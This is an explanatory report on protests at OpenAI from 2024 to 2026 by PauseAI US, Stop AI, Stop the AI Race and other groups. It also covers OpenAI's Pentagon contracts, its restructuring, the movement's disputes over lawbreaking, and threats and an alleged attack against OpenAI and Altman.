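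A document released in September 2026 raised doubts about the safety systems. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) found that an expanded version of the 2025 contract included a clause seeking a model with "minimal refusal rates", which would rarely decline a military request. A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicated that they agreed to the expanded version. OpenAI said the document was an early draft and that it had rejected the clause. A government lawyer told The Intercept that the document was the signed contract, but withdrew the confirmation hours later. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released files was marked as a draft. Without an undisputed signed copy, however, it remains unclear whether the document was the final contract.

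By then the Pentagon was also using OpenAI's products for routine tasks. Tucker (2026) reported on 31 August, in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, that the Pentagon had approved one for unclassified work.

In two and a half years, OpenAI went from cybersecurity tools to anti-drone systems and then to classified military networks. This strongly supports the worry that further steps would follow the first project, but it less strongly supports the idea that the first project led to them. Anthropic, Google and xAI signed similar Pentagon contracts in 2025, so military demand and competition between the companies may explain much of the change.

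None of this makes the 2024 announcement accurate, because the organisers were describing what OpenAI was doing at the time. They could have expressed the same fear without misleading anyone by using the wording Samin drafted in January.

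## Later demonstrations at OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

Protesters returned to OpenAI repeatedly after February 2024, but other groups organised these protests. There is no public record of PauseAI US organising another demonstration at the company's offices, although some of its supporters may have joined the later ones.

### From May 2024 to October 2026

The most likely exception is the international protest of 13 May 2024, timed to influence an AI safety summit in Seoul. PauseAI listed San Francisco as a location and referred people to the chat service Discord for details. Gordon (2024), in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, reported protests in thirteen countries, including the United States, but described only the one in London. Neither source places the San Francisco protesters at OpenAI, and they could as easily have met in a park, as Elmore's group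 did in October 2023.

PauseAI's main demand that day was for governments to regulate AI before training starts, because a dangerous capability is hard to contain once a company has created it. It asked companies only to support a pause "in principle". Another campaign took the same request to OpenAI two years later.

Stop AI, the group Kirchner had co-founded, organised the documented protests at OpenAI in 2025. In February, police arrested three of its members for blocking the company's doors, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Stop AI (2025) announced another protest for 25 July and still listed Kirchner as a contact. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*, a round-up from that summer, covers Stop AI's campaign against OpenAI and a PauseAI protest of about 60 people at Google DeepMind, but lists nothing by PauseAI US at OpenAI.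 The international PauseAI also lists no protest at OpenAI after February 2024 among its milestones, though it might leave out those by PauseAI US, a separate organisation.

On 3 March 2026, a different crowd protested against OpenAI's agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified systems. Local News Matters (2026) described people chanting through a megaphone as employees finished work, and chalking "No killer robots" on the pavement while security guards kept them off the company's property. Some held signs for QuitGPT, a boycott of OpenAI's chatbots. The report names no organiser and does not mention PauseAI. Elmore had raised the same issue two years earlier, but the protesters quoted in the report wanted limits on surveillance and weapons, not a pause. One of them, Niki Dupuis, doubted that OpenAI's limits were as strict as Anthropic's, whereas PauseAI US wants both companies to stop.

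Stop the AI Race drew the largest crowds. Its founder, Michaël Trazzi, had interviewed Elmore before her 2024 protest. On 21 March 2026, the campaign's supporters rallied at Anthropic and marched to OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The organiser counted about 200 of them, and Futurism reported Trazzi's claim that it was the biggest AI safety protest in American history. Stop AI also took part.

Trazzi's campaign asks the heads of the major laboratories to say publicly that they would pause if every other major laboratory did the same. In its invitation to a second march, Stop The AI Race pointed out that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he would be open to this. It also cited a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a laboratory closer to AGI, though the promise covers only a project that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously.

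Trazzi's request is much smaller than Elmore's. She thinks the United States should stop even if China does not, whereas a chief executive could make the promise Trazzi wants and change nothing until every competitor had made it too. The writer Robin Sloan joined the second march because the demand was clear and a company could conceivably meet it. His *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) quoted a recent statement from Anthropic's research institute that came close to meeting it. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if its competitors verifiably did the same, but the means of verifying this did not yet exist.

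The second march took place on 11 July, two weeks later than the date on the invitation. People gathered outside OpenAI, then walked to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hunter (2026), in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*, put the crowd in the hundreds, and Sloan thought it was in the "low hundreds". The estimates agree but are too rough to show whether the crowd was bigger than in March.

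Hunter also photographed a giant orange banner reading "PAUSE AI" below OpenAI's headquarters. The banner is the best evidence that anyone from either PauseAI organisation was there, but it is weak evidence that PauseAI US in particular was, because both organisations use the name and the words also describe what many of the marchers wanted.

On 20 October about two dozen people rallied at OpenAI as part of a walkout across 50 American cities and college campuses. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) credits the walkout to Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unionists had launched in August. The protesters wanted a freeze on AI development so that the public and Congress could set rules, and some carried signs about data centres' water use. An organiser from Stop the AI Race spoke at the rally.

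| Date | Organiser | Role of PauseAI US | Demand | Turnout and who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 (San Francisco; not confirmed at OpenAI) | PauseAI, as part of an international protest | Unconfirmed | Governments should stop companies building superintelligence | No figure for San Francisco |
| February 2025 | Stop AI | None; PauseAI US does not work with Stop AI | Shut down OpenAI and ban AGI permanently | Three arrests, according to Transformer's guide; no headcount |
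| 25 July 2025 (announced) | Stop AI | None; PauseAI US does not work with Stop AI | Shut down OpenAI and ban AGI permanently | No figure |
| 3 March 2026 | Not named | None reported | Opposition to the Pentagon agreement | "A crowd", according to Local News Matters |
| 21 March 2026 | Stop the AI Race | None reported | Laboratory heads should promise to pause if all the others do | About 200, by the organiser's count |
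| 11 July 2026 | Stop the AI Race | None reported; someone brought a "PAUSE AI" banner | The same conditional promise | "Hundreds", according to Hunter; "low hundreds", according to Sloan, who marched |
| 20 October 2026 | Irreplaceable | None reported | Freeze AI development while Congress sets rules | About two dozen, according to KQED |

PauseAI US was still demonstrating. Elmore told Goldman that in April 2026 she was preparing a protest on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress. Washington is a sensible place for a group whose main demand is a treaty, since OpenAI could stop only its own work.

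### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI changed its corporate form between these protests. Since 2019, a nonprofit had controlled the business and the charitable mission had taken priority over profit. A December 2024 plan would have ended both arrangements, according to *November update*, a comparison by Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the change. On 5 May 2025, OpenAI dropped part of the plan and said the nonprofit would stay in control, as O'Brien and Beaty (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*.

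OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake worth $130 billion, Common Dreams reported. According to Not For Private Gain, the mission still comes before profit in decisions about safety and security, but no longer in others. The consumer group Public Citizen objected that the arrangement would entrench leaders who answered to nobody.

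OpenAI's restructuring reopened the question of what the nonprofit could make the business do. The subject would have suited Elmore, whose main example of a failed safeguard in 2024 had been OpenAI's board, but there is no record of a PauseAI US demonstration about it. Stop the AI Race complained in its invitation to the July march that OpenAI had weakened its safety commitments while restructuring.

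### The split over lawbreaking

PauseAI US said it wanted to deliver "a moral message, never a threat", and it requires its volunteers to sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and obey the law. In the statement that circulated with WIRED's report of the November 2025 threat, the group said it plans protests in consultation with the authorities and any security staff at the site. It also described its rules on signs and keeping pavements clear.

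According to the statement, Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI because PauseAI's leaders would not let them take illegal action, such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. PauseAI US says it has not worked with Stop AI since that group began. Neither man's own account is available, but Stop AI's next actions were consistent with this one.

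Before one protest at OpenAI, Stop AI announced that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting in front of the doors, as FOX 11 Los Angeles reported in *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. A protester argued that nobody should build a system smarter than humans without proof that it would stay safe forever. No engineer can prove this about any complex machine, so in practice the condition amounts to the permanent ban that Stop AI demands.

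Stop AI also used the courts to get attention. In November 2025, with a trial over the blockades approaching, someone from its legal defence walked on stage during a public interview with Altman and served him a subpoena. By then, a judge had barred Reichstadter from OpenAI's premises. In early December he went to jail, accused of violating the order.

Elmore had ruled out disruption before the 2024 protest because she wanted the public to trust her group. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Felix De Simone, the group's organising director, gave a related reason, saying that a pause was already popular with Americans and the group's job was to turn that support into action. He also wanted to keep the issue from splitting along party lines, as climate change had. If he is right about public opinion, the group has little need to shock people into paying attention and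 could lose supporters by trying.

Trazzi thought short protests put no pressure on a company. He told Transformer that a small, brief PauseAI protest had frustrated him, and that the way to press a company was "by coming every day, by actually being annoying". In September 2025 he held a week-long hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. His complaint was about persistence and does not support Stop AI's blockades, since a hunger strike on a pavement need not break any law. It also applies to his own one-day marches in 2026.

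Elmore had few people to sustain her protests. She once said they were small because those who truly understood AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Holding a hunger strike or blocking a door takes only a few people, which may be part of the appeal of both tactics to a small movement.

Research on other movements gives some support to both sides. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, told Transformer that a radical group can draw attention to a cause and help its moderate allies. Her example was Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The public disliked the tactic, but home insulation became a prominent issue, and more moderate groups then won policy changes. Rogers also warned that violence could taint a whole movement. Within months of Stop AI's blockades, PauseAI US was answering questions about a threat of violence from a former collaborator.

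### The lockdown of November 2025

On 21 November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside. Just before 11 a.m. someone had called the police about a man allegedly making threats near the company's offices in Mission Bay. According to WIRED, OpenAI wrote in an internal message that the man, formerly of Stop AI, had "expressed interest in causing physical harm" to its employees. The company asked them to remove their badges when leaving and avoid clothes with its logo. A senior member of the security team later wrote that there was no indication of an active threat.

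Stop AI identified the man as Kirchner. The group said he had assaulted a member earlier that week for refusing him access to its money, and had renounced nonviolence. The victim feared he might buy a weapon to use against AI company employees. Stop AI expelled him and warned the police and the companies. On the Friday morning, its members found his home unlocked and empty.

Stop AI did not believe Kirchner had a weapon or the means to get one, but a voice on a police scanner recording said he might have bought several. He did not immediately answer WIRED's request for comment and was still missing in April 2026, so the allegations against him are untested.

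The difference between the groups may not have reassured OpenAI's staff much, since Kirchner had helped organise a lawful protest outside their office 21 months earlier.

### The attack on Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, a 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb Altman's house. He also went to OpenAI's headquarters, where he allegedly tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

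The suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's Discord server over two years. One, from December 2025, said it was "time to actually act", but PauseAI said none explicitly called for violence. Elmore told Goldman that the server was public and global, separate from the channels PauseAI US uses to organise, and that the suspect had never held an official role. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting there when told that it would.

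Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised both groups, argued that warnings of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even without any call to violence. She noted that Elmore had never advocated violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, cautioned against confusing people who want regulation with people who want to destroy technology. He thought ignoring their concerns could feed resentment.

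Messages on a chat server are not enough to determine whether the movement's warnings influenced the suspect. But Weiss-Blatt's criticism does point to a limit of PauseAI US's rules. The group can vet placards to keep blood off them, but it cannot drop the frightening part of its message, that AI may kill everyone, without giving up the reason for its campaign.

Elmore has more choice in how she talks about individuals. In the comments on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, readers argued over a blog post in which she invoked the Nuremberg trials while asking what should happen to those responsible for dangerous AI. Some read this as a threat, because the tribunal had applied laws written after the crimes and sentenced people to death. Others answered that societies use courts in place of violence. PauseAI US bans hyperbole on its signs that someone could take as a threat, so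 the phrase might not have passed her own group's vetting.

### OpenAI's position on slowing down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling on the industry to slow its development of more capable models. According to Yildirim (2026), in *Politicians to Humanity*, Altman supported him and said that safety concerns were one reason OpenAI was delaying its IPO. Yildirim wrote that politicians were not ready to impose a slowdown.

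Transformer reported that Altman's colleague Greg Brockman had earlier backed a network of political committees that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. The network was meant to support candidates friendly to the AI industry and oppose others.

PauseAI US wants much more than a slower pace. Companies that followed Amodei's advice could keep making their models more capable, only more slowly, while Elmore is asking governments to make them stop.
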